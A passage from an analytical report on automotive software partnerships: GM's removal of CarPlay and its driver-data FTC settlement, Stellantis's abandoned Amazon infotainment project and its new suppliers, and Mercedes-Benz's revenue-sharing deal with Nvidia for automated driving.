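GM also has a financial motive. It aimed to bring in $20 to 25 billion a year from software and services by 2030, assuming 30 million connected vehicles. That works out to an average of roughly $670 to $830 per vehicle each year, or $56 to $69 a month, which is more than the price of two $25 monthly subscriptions to Super Cruise, GM's hands-free driving system.

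Actual revenue is far lower than projected. GM recognised nearly $2 billion from OnStar (its connected services), Super Cruise and other software in the first nine months of 2025, according to GM (2025). At that rate, a full year would bring in about $2.7 billion, or 11 to 13% of the projection. GM (2026) reported total revenue of $50.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The business is growing quickly, though. GM had more than 11 million OnStar subscribers, up 34% in a year. GM (2025) reported more than 500,000 Super Cruise subscribers, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Deferred revenue, money customers have paid for services GM has yet to provide, was almost $5 billion.

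The removal of CarPlay probably does not explain this growth. Most of GM's cars still had phone projection in 2025, and neither emergency calling nor hands-free driving competes with anything on an iPhone. The removal should matter more for things GM has barely begun to sell, such as media, in-car purchases and advertising.

### Google in Apple's place

According to Auto123, GM has presented its plan as a way to depend less on Apple and Google. The plan clearly reduces its dependence on Apple, but the built-in system comes from a partnership with Google that began in 2019. *Is GM's new software a sign that it will bring CarPlay back* (Dow, 2026) describes the software in the electric cars as co-developed by the two companies. *GM unveils "eyes-off" driving in 2028 while phasing out Apple CarPlay* (ConsumerAffairs) reported that Google's Gemini will be the conversational assistant. GM says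 it is also working on its own AI but has given no date.

This arrangement gives GM more control than CarPlay does. GM decides how the screen looks, where its subscriptions appear and which of the car's functions an app can access. But Google still runs the map and the assistant, the services drivers use most, and it can learn from them what drivers are looking for.

Removing phone projection may have weakened GM's bargaining position with Google. If Google asks for a higher licence fee, a carmaker that offers CarPlay can drop the built-in Google Maps, and iPhone owners will hardly notice. Dropping it from an electric Blazer, which has no CarPlay, would leave drivers without the map they know. The eight free years cover only about half the life of an average American car, so GM, Google and the car's later owners will have to settle who pays after that.

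In a small example of the change, GM told dealers that a new Android version for the 2026 Chevrolet Equinox EV would remove Amazon's Alexa and keep Google Assistant. GM gave no reason in its notes. Owners now have one fewer alternative to Google, though few may have used Alexa, and there is no evidence that Google asked for its removal.

### The Blazer and the Prologue

GM builds Honda's electric Prologue on the same technical base as its own Chevrolet Blazer EV, but only the Prologue has CarPlay. *CarPlay in GM Trucks* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by the blogger Matthew Haughey, who called this an accidental experiment. According to Haughey, the Honda outsold the Chevrolet by 43%, 73% and 166% in successive periods.

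The first two figures match the companies' American sales reports. In 2024 Honda sold 33,017 Prologues and GM sold 23,115 Blazer EVs, a 43% lead for Honda. In 2025 the totals were 39,194 and 22,637, a 73% lead. The third figure, 166%, covers only part of 2026 and means that Honda sold about 2.7 Prologues for every Blazer EV.

Haughey assumes that the two cars are otherwise much the same, but buyers faced several other differences. GM stopped selling the Blazer in December 2023 because of software faults, after reviewers' cars had broken down, and resumed in March 2024, just as the Prologue reached dealers. Buyers who had read those reviews had a good reason to choose the Honda even if they didn't own an iPhone.

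Leases probably mattered more than list prices. When GM resumed sales, it cut the Blazer's starting price to about $50,200, compared with about $48,800 for the Prologue, and it later added a cheaper version. Honda had no other electric car under its own name in the United States, so it had a strong reason to keep the Prologue selling, and it offered leases at well under $300 a month.

Chevrolet's dealers also sold the Equinox EV, which starts at about $35,000, far less than the Blazer, and also lacks CarPlay. GM sold 57,945 of them in 2025, more than Honda's total for the Prologue. Some of those buyers would surely have bought a Blazer without the Equinox as an option, whereas Honda's customers had only the Prologue. The Equinox's sales also show that many people will buy an electric car without CarPlay if the price is low enough.

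The effect of brand is harder to separate from that of CarPlay. One of Tsai's readers, commenting as Plume, would have expected roughly these numbers with or without CarPlay because Honda is the stronger brand. Plume would find the result more convincing if the Chevrolet had been the one with CarPlay and had won.

GM also built the Acura ZDX for Honda's luxury brand, on the same platform as the Cadillac Lyriq, and both cars have CarPlay. In 2024 Cadillac sold about 28,400 Lyriqs and Acura about 7,400 ZDXs, though the ZDX was on sale for only part of the year. Brand, price and timing can therefore produce a larger gap than the one between the Prologue and the Blazer, even when both cars have CarPlay.

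Haughey's explanation also can't fully account for the growth in the Prologue's lead from 43% to 166%, because the Prologue had CarPlay and the Blazer lacked it in all three periods. Perhaps more buyers learned that the Blazer had no CarPlay. But the federal tax credit for electric cars also ended in September 2025, and after that each company's discounts and unsold stock could have greatly affected its sales.

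GM very likely lost some Blazer sales because the car lacked CarPlay. The comparison doesn't show how many, and attributing the whole gap to GM's decision would be a mistake.

### How many buyers GM can afford to lose

Surveys suggest that many buyers care about CarPlay, but the reported claims differ in strength. Apple said in 2022 that 79% of American buyers would only consider a car that works with CarPlay. Its presentation didn't include the sample size or the survey question. S&P Global Mobility cites Apple as saying that over 80% of new-car buyers look for CarPlay before they decide. That is a much weaker claim despite the higher percentage, because someone who looks for CarPlay may still buy a car without it.

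The consulting firm McKinsey reported in 2023 that almost half of car buyers would not buy a car without CarPlay or Android Auto, and that 85% of people who had one of them preferred it to the car's own system. McKinsey is a better source than Apple because it has no phone system to sell, but people can insist on a feature in a survey without giving anything up, while in a showroom they may have to pay thousands of dollars more for it. Tesla has never offered CarPlay and still became the largest seller of electric cars in the United States.

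GM is betting that the extra revenue from its own system will outweigh the sales it loses by dropping CarPlay. Suppose, using invented figures, that GM earns $3,000 on each car and another $500 over the car's life if drivers use its system instead of a phone. With CarPlay, it would earn $3 million from 1,000 buyers. Without CarPlay, it would earn $3,500 per car and need only about 857 buyers to match that, so it could lose one buyer in seven without earning less. If its system added only $100 per car, losing one buyer in thirty would leave GM worse off.

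If nearly half of buyers really refused to buy a car without phone projection, dropping the feature would lose GM money at almost any plausible level of subscription income, but it could be profitable if most of them changed their minds after a test drive. GM, which knows better than anyone how many customers it lost, has kept CarPlay in its pickups.

### Carmakers that refuse CarPlay Ultra

Other carmakers have mostly kept ordinary CarPlay but objected to CarPlay Ultra, the larger version. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz, Audi, Volvo, Polestar and Renault told the Financial Times that they had no plans to use it. The newspaper quoted a Renault executive who had told Apple not to "invade our own systems". Renault, Volvo and Polestar were willing to give a technology company a large role on their screens, but they had already chosen Google for the built-in system and didn't want Apple to cover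 it up.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, supports ordinary CarPlay because he thinks Ford has no right to interrupt a customer's digital life, Fortune (2025) reported. He was much less comfortable with Apple's reach into the rest of the car, and asked, "Do you want the Apple brand to start the car?" He also raised the possibility of Apple limiting the car's speed or deciding who may drive it. CarPlay Ultra does neither, but the worry is about what Apple might do next once drivers expect to run the whole car from their phones.

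When Apple launched CarPlay Ultra, it named Hyundai, Kia and Genesis as brands that would adopt it. Eighteen months later, Aston Martin was still the only carmaker selling it, according to iTouch.hu's *BMW kihagyja a CarPlay Ultra támogatását* (2026). Aston Martin makes only several thousand cars a year, and it gains more from Apple's engineering than it could from selling its own subscriptions.

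BMW gave the clearest refusal of CarPlay Ultra in late November 2026. Claudia Maier, BMW's head of digital technology, said the company wanted to keep data in-house, where it could protect them best. Stephan Durach, who is responsible for its interfaces, said BMW's own displays could do more than Apple's system, which BMW does not plan to test. *BMW Says No To Apple CarPlay Ultra* (Boeriu, 2026) also gave data as the main reason. *The Reason Why BMW Won't Use Apple CarPlay Ultra* (Corbett, 2026) reported that BMW will continue to support ordinary CarPlay. On 3 December, *BMW Is Doubling Down On Its Rejection Of CarPlay Ultra* (Greenbaum, 2026) described the company's position as hardening.

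On the same day, Apple Music became available as a built-in app in about two million BMW and MINI cars, according to *Apple Music startet nativ bei BMW und MINI* (Schwarzenbach, 2026). Apple keeps the music subscription, while BMW decides where the app sits on the screen. BMW is evidently willing to work with Apple on those terms. It risks little by refusing CarPlay Ultra, because iPhone owners still get the version they know and no large rival yet sells the new one. If Hyundai and Kia launch it and drivers like it, the risk will grow.

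### The case over GM's driver data

GM's record is a reason to doubt BMW's assumption that drivers are better off if the carmaker keeps their data. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused GM and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting and selling data from millions of cars without drivers' informed consent.

GM collected the data from the cars, in some cases recording their location every three seconds. It offered a feature called Smart Driver as a way for people to improve their driving. According to the FTC, the sign-up process was misleading, and some customers didn't realise that they had joined. GM then passed records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to the data brokers LexisNexis and Verisk, which supplied insurers.

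The New York Times had reported in March 2024 how this affected one Chevrolet Bolt driver, whose insurance premium had risen by 21%. The file that the driver requested from LexisNexis listed 640 trips over six months, with times, distances and any sharp braking. GM ended both brokers' access that month and later closed Smart Driver. The newspaper's source put GM's income from the programme in the low millions of dollars a year, which was tiny compared with its software target and the damage to its reputation.

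CarPlay would not have prevented any of this. The Bolt had it, and the car's own modem sent the records whether or not the driver had connected a phone. Phone projection keeps searches and music away from the carmaker but passes them to Apple and to app companies, which have their own data practices. GM's newer electric cars route more of the driver's activity through a system GM manages, so its consent rules matter more than they did in the Bolt.

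GM settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC made its order final in January 2026. GM must get drivers' clear consent before it collects or shares most data from their cars, and must let them see and delete the data it holds. It must also let them turn off precise location tracking where the car allows it. The order lasts 20 years, but its outright ban on giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies such as LexisNexis ends after five.

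## Stellantis and Amazon: the in-car software project that ended

While GM was developing its screen software with Google, Stellantis chose Amazon for a similar job. Stellantis owns 14 car brands, including Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat. Stellantis and Amazon announced their plans in January 2022 and confirmed in May 2025 that they were ending the software project, before it had reached any customer's car. Stellantis kept Amazon as a cloud provider and also signed a five-year agreement with Microsoft in April 2026.

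### Each company as the other's customer

Amazon (2022) announced agreements with Stellantis covering in-car software, cloud computing and delivery vans. The software was for STLA SmartCockpit, an infotainment system that Stellantis wanted in millions of cars from 2024. It would offer navigation, entertainment, an app store, shopping and payments, with Amazon's Alexa as the voice assistant. Drivers would be able to check on their homes from the car, or ask Alexa at home to warm up the cabin.

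Stellantis also made AWS its preferred cloud provider for vehicle platforms. It planned to move connected-car data from all its brands and regions to AWS, and to train more than 5,000 developers and engineers in AWS technology by 2024.

Under a separate van agreement, Amazon would be the first commercial customer for the electric Ram ProMaster, due in 2023. Stellantis had supplied Amazon with tens of thousands of delivery vans since 2018, and the companies expected to put thousands of the electric vans on the road every year. Ram first sold the electric van as a 2024-model step van, and cargo versions were due at dealers in the second quarter of 2025, according to Stellantis' *Ram Announces Orders Now Open for All-new 2025 Ram ProMaster EV*. Neither company seems to have published how many Amazon bought.

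Stellantis and Amazon bought from each other, so each had something to withhold in a dispute. If Amazon had raised its software fees, Stellantis could have offered smaller discounts on vans. But Amazon also bought electric vans from Rivian, so it did not depend on Stellantis for them. There is no evidence that either company used one agreement to pressure the other.

SmartCockpit had several other partners. A month before Amazon joined, Stellantis (2021) had said that the system would come from Mobile Drive, its joint venture with the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Mobile Drive kept a role, and in April 2022 Qualcomm (2022) announced that it would supply the chips. Stellantis's chief technology officer, Ned Curic, knew Amazon's technology well from working on Alexa for cars there.

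### What the payments imply

The companies did not publish their financial terms. According to a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, Stellantis would pay Amazon for access to the software in each car, plus maintenance fees, and Amazon would pay Stellantis an incentive when a driver used the car to sign up for a service such as Amazon's music subscription.

Stellantis would therefore owe money on every car, even if the owner never bought anything from Amazon. Suppose, with invented figures, that Amazon charges €50 per car and pays Stellantis €20 for each new music subscriber. If one driver in five signs up, Stellantis gets back an average of €4 per car. A rival music service that paid €30 per subscriber would bring in €6 at the same sign-up rate, so Stellantis would rather show that one first. Amazon would still collect its €50, but if a subscriber is worth €100 to it over the years,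 it would lose €20 per car in expected music income. The companies could easily disagree about which service to show first.

Stellantis and Amazon could also disagree over whose account the driver uses. A driver who uses Alexa and shops and pays through Amazon will probably sign in with an Amazon account, which already holds a delivery address and a payment card. But Stellantis needs a direct connection to that driver if it wants to sell, say, a towing feature three years later. The announcement promised shopping and payments but did not specify whose account would handle them or whether Stellantis would earn a commission.

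Having fourteen brands also makes software expensive for Stellantis to adapt. If it costs €10 million to give a brand its own design and functions, a brand that sells a million cars pays €10 per car, and one that sells 40,000 pays €250. Stellantis was free to create special features for each brand, but the companies did not say who would pay for the work. Stellantis wanted a Jeep to feel different from a Fiat. Amazon, however, hoped to sell the system to other carmakers later, according to Reuters, so it had a reason to prefer code that would suit any car.

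The companies or Reuters reported the payments, the planned features and Amazon's hopes for other customers. The conflicts are inferences from those facts. No published report shows that Stellantis and Amazon fought over accounts, promotion or the cost of adapting the software.

### A missed launch and a "mutual" decision

SmartCockpit was one of three linked systems. It ran on STLA Brain, the car's central computers and basic software, and Stellantis was developing it alongside STLA AutoDrive, a driver-assistance system. In 2024 WardsAuto reported that all three would reach cars in 2025. Stellantis has since changed the dates again, according to the technology presentation at its investor day (Stellantis, 2026) and the plan it published that day.

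| System | Launch planned in 2021 | Launch expected in 2024 | Launch planned in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STLA Brain | 2024 | 2025 | 2027 in Europe, 2028 in the United States |
| STLA SmartCockpit | 2024 | 2025 | 2027 |
| STLA AutoDrive | 2024 | 2025 | 2027, with door-to-door hands-free driving in 2028 |

On 28 May 2025, after Reuters asked about the SmartCockpit partnership, Stellantis and Amazon confirmed that it was "winding down". They called the decision mutual and said it would let each team focus on work that would "better align with our evolving strategies". In *Amazon and Stellantis' Big Plan to Revolutionize In-Car Tech Is Dead*, Glon (2025) was scathing about how little this explained. Reuters could not find a single reason for the decision, but one of its sources said most of Amazon's staff on the project had left or moved to other work.

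The decision may have been mutual, as each company could have wanted to stop for its own reasons. Amazon had wanted a product to compete with Google's in-car services, but after more than three years its showcase customer had no cars on sale with the software. Stellantis had disappointing sales, and its shares had fallen by about 40% in 2024, so it had less patience for a late project. But the two companies still do business with each other, so they would also have good reason to call the decision mutual if only one of them had wanted it.

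Delays are the best-documented problem, but they were not all Amazon's fault. AutoDrive, which Stellantis had planned to develop with BMW, also slipped from 2024 to 2027. SmartCockpit needed STLA Brain, so it would have been late even if Amazon had finished its part on time. Its launch is now two years later than the date Stellantis gave in 2024, although a different supplier has taken over.

Costs may have mattered too, as they did when Ford gave up its own new architecture, but neither Stellantis nor Amazon has said what SmartCockpit cost or whether it went over budget.

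Stellantis also changed chief executives. Carlos Tavares, who had announced the deal, left abruptly in late 2024. Amazon lost an important supporter when he left, but Curic stayed in charge of technology. The project was already winding down when Stellantis named Antonio Filosa as Tavares's successor, on the day the Reuters story appeared.

Stellantis's software revenue target could also have caused tension. The company wanted about €20 billion a year by 2030 from 34 million connected cars, all less than five years old, which is almost €590 per car each year. Amazon's incentives in the invented example came to €4 per car, so Stellantis would have had to earn nearly all of the money in other ways. It therefore had a strong reason to keep control of what it sold on the screen.

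Besides the screen, the target covered data services for fleets, higher car prices and resale values, and customers who came back for servicing. Stellantis was also well short of the number of connected cars it needed, which Amazon's software could not have fixed. It had 12 million suitable cars in 2021 and needed 26 million by 2026, but WardsAuto put the figure at 13.8 million in 2024. The company then had more than five million paid subscriptions, for services such as satellite radio and tracking stolen cars.

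### The next software supplier

Five months after the Amazon project ended, Stellantis announced a replacement. Applied Intuition (2025), a Californian company that makes software and development tools for vehicles, said it would supply an infotainment platform for all Stellantis brands. Reuters' sources had mentioned Google's Android as another possible base for SmartCockpit, but the announcement did not name an operating system.

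Applied Intuition described its product as "white-box", meaning that the customer can see and change the software's inner workings. Unlike Amazon, the company has no music service or online shop to promote to drivers. The choice would make sense for a carmaker that wanted more control over its screen, but equally for one that wanted to finish sooner, which is the reason Curic gave. In Applied Intuition's *Inside the Vehicle OS Partnership Powering Stellantis's AI-Defined Future* (2026), Curic said that an infotainment system usually takes three or four years and that this one would take less than two.

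SmartCockpit is due in 2027 in a new family of European cars and in the Jeep Grand Cherokee in North America. It was still in development in November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The best thing that you can do for your career …*.

In May 2026 Stellantis extended its partnership with Applied Intuition to STLA Brain. Each company remained free to work with others, and they had yet to agree on the final scope and terms, according to Stellantis (2026). The two companies could still become closely tied. Applied Intuition expects to become "embedded" in how Stellantis develops its cars, and says its platform provides 50 to 70% of the software work before a new vehicle programme begins. If that is right, Stellantis will save a great deal on each new model, but would have to redo all that work if it left the partnership.

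Stellantis has replaced Amazon, which also wanted to sell things to Stellantis drivers, with Applied Intuition. The new supplier may be harder to remove from the car because it will work on both the screen and the software underneath it, while Amazon worked mainly on the screen. Qualcomm has remained a supplier throughout. Qualcomm (2026) announced that Stellantis would use its chips for driver assistance as well as for the cockpit and connectivity.

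S&P Global describes the 2026 strategy as a move from heavy in-house development towards partnerships. The change seems smaller for these three systems, because Stellantis was already relying on Foxconn and BMW for two of them in 2021 and has mostly changed partners since.

### Why Amazon kept the cloud business

When they ended the SmartCockpit project, the companies said that Stellantis would keep using AWS and that Alexa would remain available in some of its cars. Stellantis could keep using AWS because its cloud services are separate from the software that runs the car's screen. For example, when a Jeep owner locks the car from a phone app, the request goes through the cloud without involving the screen.

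Leaving the screen project was also much easier than leaving AWS would have been. No customer had a car with Amazon's version of SmartCockpit, so Stellantis had no owners to support and no old versions to update. It lost the time and money it had spent. AWS was already storing and updating data for cars on the road, so leaving it would have meant a slow migration like the one Volkswagen would face with Azure. If Stellantis had waited until a few million cars had the new screen software, it would have been locked into that as well.

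Amazon had good reason to keep the hosting contract, because AWS charges for computing and storage regardless of who writes the software for the car's screen. It can also sell the same services to a carmaker that uses Google's maps and voice assistant. Amazon gave up a chance to promote its shopping and subscriptions to millions of drivers, but it could still earn money by providing cloud services for their cars.

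### The agreement with Microsoft

On 16 April 2026 Stellantis announced a five-year agreement with Microsoft, with which it had a longstanding relationship. Joint teams would develop more than 100 AI projects in areas such as customer care, vehicle testing and predictive maintenance, according to Microsoft (2026). All Stellantis employees already had Copilot Chat, and the company would start with 20,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Stellantis would also run a security centre that uses AI to watch for attacks on its computers, factories and connected cars.

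The largest change may be to Stellantis's own data centres. The company wants to cut their footprint by 60% by 2029 as it modernises its systems with Microsoft's Azure. The announcement does not specify whether "footprint" means floor space, servers or buildings, or how much of the work Stellantis will move to Azure and how much it will switch off.

Stellantis could give up the Copilot licences fairly easily. Its employees might complain, but they could switch to another company's assistant. Closing a data centre is harder to undo. Once Stellantis has sold the equipment and the people who ran it have left, it can't credibly threaten to bring the work back in-house. The cuts are due by 2029 and the agreement runs until 2031, so Stellantis would enter renewal talks with less computing capacity of its own than it has now.

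Stellantis would still have AWS and, like Volkswagen, can use its experience with one provider when it negotiates with the other. The Microsoft agreement makes Stellantis less dependent on Amazon but more dependent on rented computing. How much bargaining power it gains will depend on how easily it can move programs between the two providers. The announcement mentions neither a price nor exclusive rights for Microsoft.

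There is no sign that Microsoft is taking over Amazon's work for connected cars. The agreement focuses on Stellantis's internal operations, although the security centre will also cover the cars and Azure will support some connected services. Stellantis (2026) named neither Microsoft nor Amazon among the technology partners in its plan that May, but this is weak evidence because the list was incomplete and mainly covered technology for the car itself.

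### Data rights in the public documents

The announcements reveal little about who may use the data. Amazon described a plan to move vehicle data to AWS but did not say what it could do with the data, or who would keep the records of what drivers asked Alexa or bought in the car. Microsoft referred to insights from "secure, encrypted data" and gave the example of a Peugeot driver who receives advice on saving energy in town.

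Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, but it does not settle what the companies may do with it. A contract would have to specify whether Microsoft can use the data to improve its own products, how long it may keep the data, and what happens to the data when the agreement ends. Stellantis may well have secured strict terms on all of this, but the public documents don't show whether it did.

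The announcement says that Stellantis and Microsoft will develop the AI projects together, but not who will own the results. If the two companies trained a model to predict gearbox failures from Stellantis's repair records, Stellantis would want to keep it from competitors, while Microsoft could earn more by selling something similar to Ford. AWS planned to do much the same with the data software it developed with BMW.

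### What became of the €20 billion

In its Dare Forward 2030 plan, Stellantis projected that software and services would bring in 20% of its revenue in 2030. It expected total revenue to reach €300 billion, so that share would have been €60 billion. This was three times the software target, so the category must have included much more than software. In 2025, Stellantis had revenue of €153.5 billion and lost €22.3 billion, according to Constellation Research's *How Stellantis aims to leverage AI, technology for turnaround* (2026).

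The plan that replaced it in May 2026, FaSTLAne 2030, aims for 35% of the cars Stellantis sells to have at least one of the three systems by 2030, and more than 70% by 2035. Neither the announcement of the plan nor the technology presentation gives a target for software revenue. Stellantis presented its financial targets separately that day, so the omission does not prove that it has abandoned the €20 billion target.

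Even so, the new schedule makes the old target very hard to reach. Stellantis had counted on income from cars less than five years old, and most cars of that age in 2030 will have none of the three systems. It can continue to sell subscriptions for older technology, but it had expected much of the growth to come from cars it could keep updating with new features.

Executives now talk more about saving money. Stellantis said that SmartCockpit would replace 12 separate systems, and that changes to its current driver-assistance system would cut that system's cost by 70%. These savings matter because the company's margin is low. Lichtenberg reported an adjusted operating margin of 1.8% in the second quarter of 2026, and Filosa wants 7% by 2030. At 2025 revenue, that increase would add about €8 billion a year to operating profit. Stellantis plans to find much of it through a programme to cut annual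 costs by €6 billion by 2028.

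## Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia: sharing the work and revenue of automated driving

The chip company Nvidia supplies the computer and driving software for Mercedes-Benz's new cars at a low initial price, and takes a share of what drivers pay for assisted driving. Stellantis, by contrast, was to pay Amazon for every car, whether or not the driver bought anything. The Nvidia deal lowered Mercedes's costs when nobody knew how many drivers would pay for assisted driving. But Nvidia also works for Mercedes's competitors, and what it learns from one carmaker's cars can improve another's.

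### From the 2020 promise to October 2026

Mercedes-Benz announced the alliance in June 2020. The companies planned to put a new Nvidia computer into every next-generation Mercedes, starting in 2024. The computer's main purpose would be to drive regular routes from address to address, and owners could buy more functions through over-the-air updates during the life of the car.

The plan covered automation at Levels 2 and 3, and up to Level 4 for parking. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver within a permitted area and set of conditions (Nordqvist, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*). The industry also uses "Level 2++" for supervised systems that can handle city streets.

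The first car with the new design, the electric CLA, went on sale in 2025, but Nvidia's city-driving software came later. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the Mercedes would be on the road with it in the first quarter, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). 42HOW's *Is Nvidia Ready to Dominate Autonomous Driving?* (2026) dates the American debut to January. Xinzhou Wu, who runs Nvidia's car business, later spoke of a rollout across the United States by the end of 2026, in The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026). Perhaps some of these dates refer to the first equipped cars and others to when most owners can use the software, which was at least a year late by either measure.

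Mercedes sells the system as MB.Drive Assist Pro. *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a video of Wu and Huang riding through San Francisco in a CLA, past construction sites and double-parked cars. Nvidia said the driver never had to take over, but the video was edited and came from Nvidia. The driver still has to supervise the system. Level 3 remained a goal for the alliance in October 2026, according to *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter). Mercedes had sold a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, since 2022, but in an earlier generation of cars.

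On 16 October 2026 Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia extended their partnership, partly to offer Level 4 luxury-car services. Nordqvist reported that they gave no launch date or financial terms. Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's technology chief, called Nvidia "our most important strategic partner in automated driving", according to Zurvas (2026) in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*.

### Who does what

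Nvidia provides most of the technology that drives the car. Its Hyperion platform is a standard set of computers and sensors. The Halos operating system runs on those computers and provides safety checks, and the driving software runs on top of Halos. Nvidia also has computers and programs in its data centres for training and simulation. In 2020, it described this part of the work as extending from raw data collection to validation.

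Mercedes provides the car and MB.OS, its operating system, which connects the driving functions with the rest of the vehicle and handles updates. It also has to get each model approved, and it sells the result under its own brand. Wu told The Verge that with Mercedes, Nvidia works like "a tier one, or tier 1.5". Engineers from both companies adapt Nvidia's software to the way Mercedes wants its cars to drive.

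The car runs two driving programs at once. One is a neural network that turns camera images directly into a path. The other, which Nvidia calls the classical stack, checks every path the network proposes. It is made of separate components that engineers can test one by one. Hawkins quotes Huang as saying they keep both because, with the AI model, "we don't know what it can't do".

This design limits Mercedes's control. Mercedes engineers can ask for gentler braking or a different on-screen warning, but if the network misjudges cyclists, it has to be retrained, and Nvidia has the training system.

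The companies negotiate legal responsibility in advance. Wu told 42HOW that carmakers would bear some of it and that "some aspects might rest with NVIDIA". At Levels 3 and 4, he expects the provider to be responsible instead of the driver. Carmakers, software suppliers and ride-hailing companies are still discussing how to divide that responsibility. MacDuffie and colleagues expect liability to keep carmakers in charge, but this effect would weaken if Nvidia took on a large part of the liability.

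### One improvement, from the street to the update

Suppose a CLA comes up behind a delivery van stopped in a narrow street. The car waits too long, and the driver takes over. A recording of those few seconds could help engineers improve the software.

Nvidia needs Mercedes to get recordings from customers' cars, because Mercedes runs the data connection and deals with the owners, whose consent may be needed. Wu told The Verge that Nvidia trains its model on all the data from its projects with different carmakers, and shares data from those projects with the carmakers. He did not make clear whether Mercedes can see recordings from a competitor's cars, or how much of the data comes from customers' cars rather than test vehicles. Carmakers agree to pool data partly because large test fleets are expensive to run and would all record much the same things.

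Mercedes needs Nvidia to train the driving model. Nvidia's engineers produce about ten versions of it a day, which takes a great deal of computing. Even Wu's division can't get as much as it wants, so he bargains with colleagues almost every week over Nvidia's own supply of processors, and sometimes needs Huang's help. An improvement that matters to Mercedes may therefore have to wait while Nvidia uses the processors for work unrelated to cars.

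Training also makes it hard for Mercedes to take back what its cars have contributed. A recording of a stopped van on a narrow street slightly changes a huge number of the model's numerical settings, and other carmakers' recordings change the same settings. If Mercedes left, it could keep its copy of the recording, but Nvidia's model would still be better at handling stopped vans. Only a contract could stop Nvidia from using that model for other customers, and the companies have not published theirs.

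Next, Nvidia's software rebuilds the street as a simulation. Engineers can change the weather or make a pedestrian step out earlier, so they can create many tests from one recording. Wu spoke of running five million tests a day. He also said that Nvidia can share the artificial data it generates with every company in its programme. Recordings from Mercedes cars could therefore help improve automated driving in Volvos.

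When the new version is ready, Nvidia again depends on Mercedes to release it. Mercedes has to check that it works with the brakes and steering of each car model and meets the rules in each country, then send the update to customers' cars through MB.OS. Nvidia earns no additional income from the improvement until then.

Mercedes will need Nvidia's help with those cars for a long time, because many cars last more than 15 years. Wu said Nvidia commits to supporting each generation of chips and driving technology for 10 to 15 years, which he called "almost insane" by Silicon Valley's standards.

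### A lower price now for a share of later sales

Mercedes's chief executive, Ola Källenius, said in February 2023, "You only pay for a heavily subsidized chip", and the partners then try to maximise their joint revenue, according to Cyprus Mail's *mercedes benz cars to have supercomputers unveils google partnership* (2023). Wu said in April 2026 that Nvidia charged no development fee and received a share each time Mercedes sold the driving option. 42HOW published Wu's remarks in a machine translation that sometimes confuses him with a colleague, so the exact wording is uncertain, but his account agrees with Källenius's. Neither man said what percentage Nvidia receives.

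An example with invented figures shows how sharing revenue shifts risk from Mercedes to Nvidia. Suppose Mercedes sells 100,000 cars with the computer and offers automated driving as a €4,000 option. If it paid in full, it would owe Nvidia €140 million for chips and development and keep all the income from the option. If it shared the revenue, it would pay €40 million at the start and give Nvidia half of that income.

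| Drivers who buy the option | Mercedes's result, paying in full | Mercedes's result, sharing sales | Nvidia's income, paid in full | Nvidia's income, sharing sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −€100 million | −€20 million | €140 million | €60 million |
| 50,000 | €60 million | €60 million | €140 million | €140 million |
| 70,000 | €140 million | €100 million | €140 million | €180 million |

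If the work costs Nvidia €100 million and Mercedes pays in full, Nvidia makes a profit of €40 million however many drivers buy the option. If the companies share the sales revenue instead, Nvidia loses €40 million when only 10,000 drivers buy it and makes €80 million when 70,000 do. Compared with paying in full, sharing leaves Mercedes €80 million better off at the lower sales figure and €40 million worse off at the higher one, so it works like insurance against weak sales.

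Mercedes had good reason to want that insurance. Källenius said in 2023 that nobody knew how big the "pot of gold" from software would be. Mercedes had more than €1 billion in software-enabled revenue in 2022 and expected that to reach high single-digit billions by 2030. Relative to total revenue, this forecast was lower than the targets of GM and Stellantis.

The actual price of the option suggests that demand was indeed uncertain. 42HOW reports a price of $3,950 for three years, on a car that starts at about $47,000. That is about $110 a month, compared with $99 for Tesla's system. 42HOW also reports that outside China, where carmakers mostly sell such systems as options, few drivers buy them, so carmakers raise prices to recover their costs, which reduces sales further.

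Three-year terms also make renewals important. Suppose 30,000 of the drivers in the example pay another €2,000 each to keep the function. That brings in €60 million with hardly any new hardware cost. If the sharing rule covers renewals, €30 million of it goes to Nvidia. The chip subsidy was a single payment, but Mercedes could be giving up income for as long as people drive the car.

The partners could also disagree about what counts as a sale. To sell more cars, Mercedes might want to include the function in the price of every car, as Chinese carmakers often do. That would leave no option income to share, and Nvidia would ask for part of the car's price instead. If Mercedes gave the option away to clear unsold stock, Nvidia would lose €2,000 per car in the example. There is no public evidence of such a dispute.

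Wu said in April 2026 that Nvidia would stop sharing profits on Level 2++ systems, which should make them cheaper for drivers. He did not say when this would apply to Mercedes or what Nvidia would charge instead. If Nvidia charged a fixed fee per car, Mercedes would again bear the risk of weak demand and keep the income from strong demand.

Wu told The Verge that, at higher levels of automation, Nvidia hopes for a percentage of the revenue from every mile that cars drive autonomously. He said cars worldwide cover 13 trillion miles a year. At a hypothetical rate of one cent a mile, Nvidia would receive $130 billion a year if all those miles were autonomous. A car driven autonomously for 10,000 miles a year would cost its owner or carmaker $1,500 over 15 years. For a carmaker, accepting such a charge would be more like renting the ability to drive from Nvidia than buying a part.

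### Control of the design and the advantage of many customers

Cyprus Mail reported in 2023 that Mercedes planned to stop patching together software from many suppliers, control the core itself and bring in partners for the rest. Mercedes would then design the overall system, and Nvidia would be one of several companies building parts of it. MB.OS, Mercedes's own operating system, gives it some of that control because it lets Mercedes decide how a supplier's driving software connects to the car.

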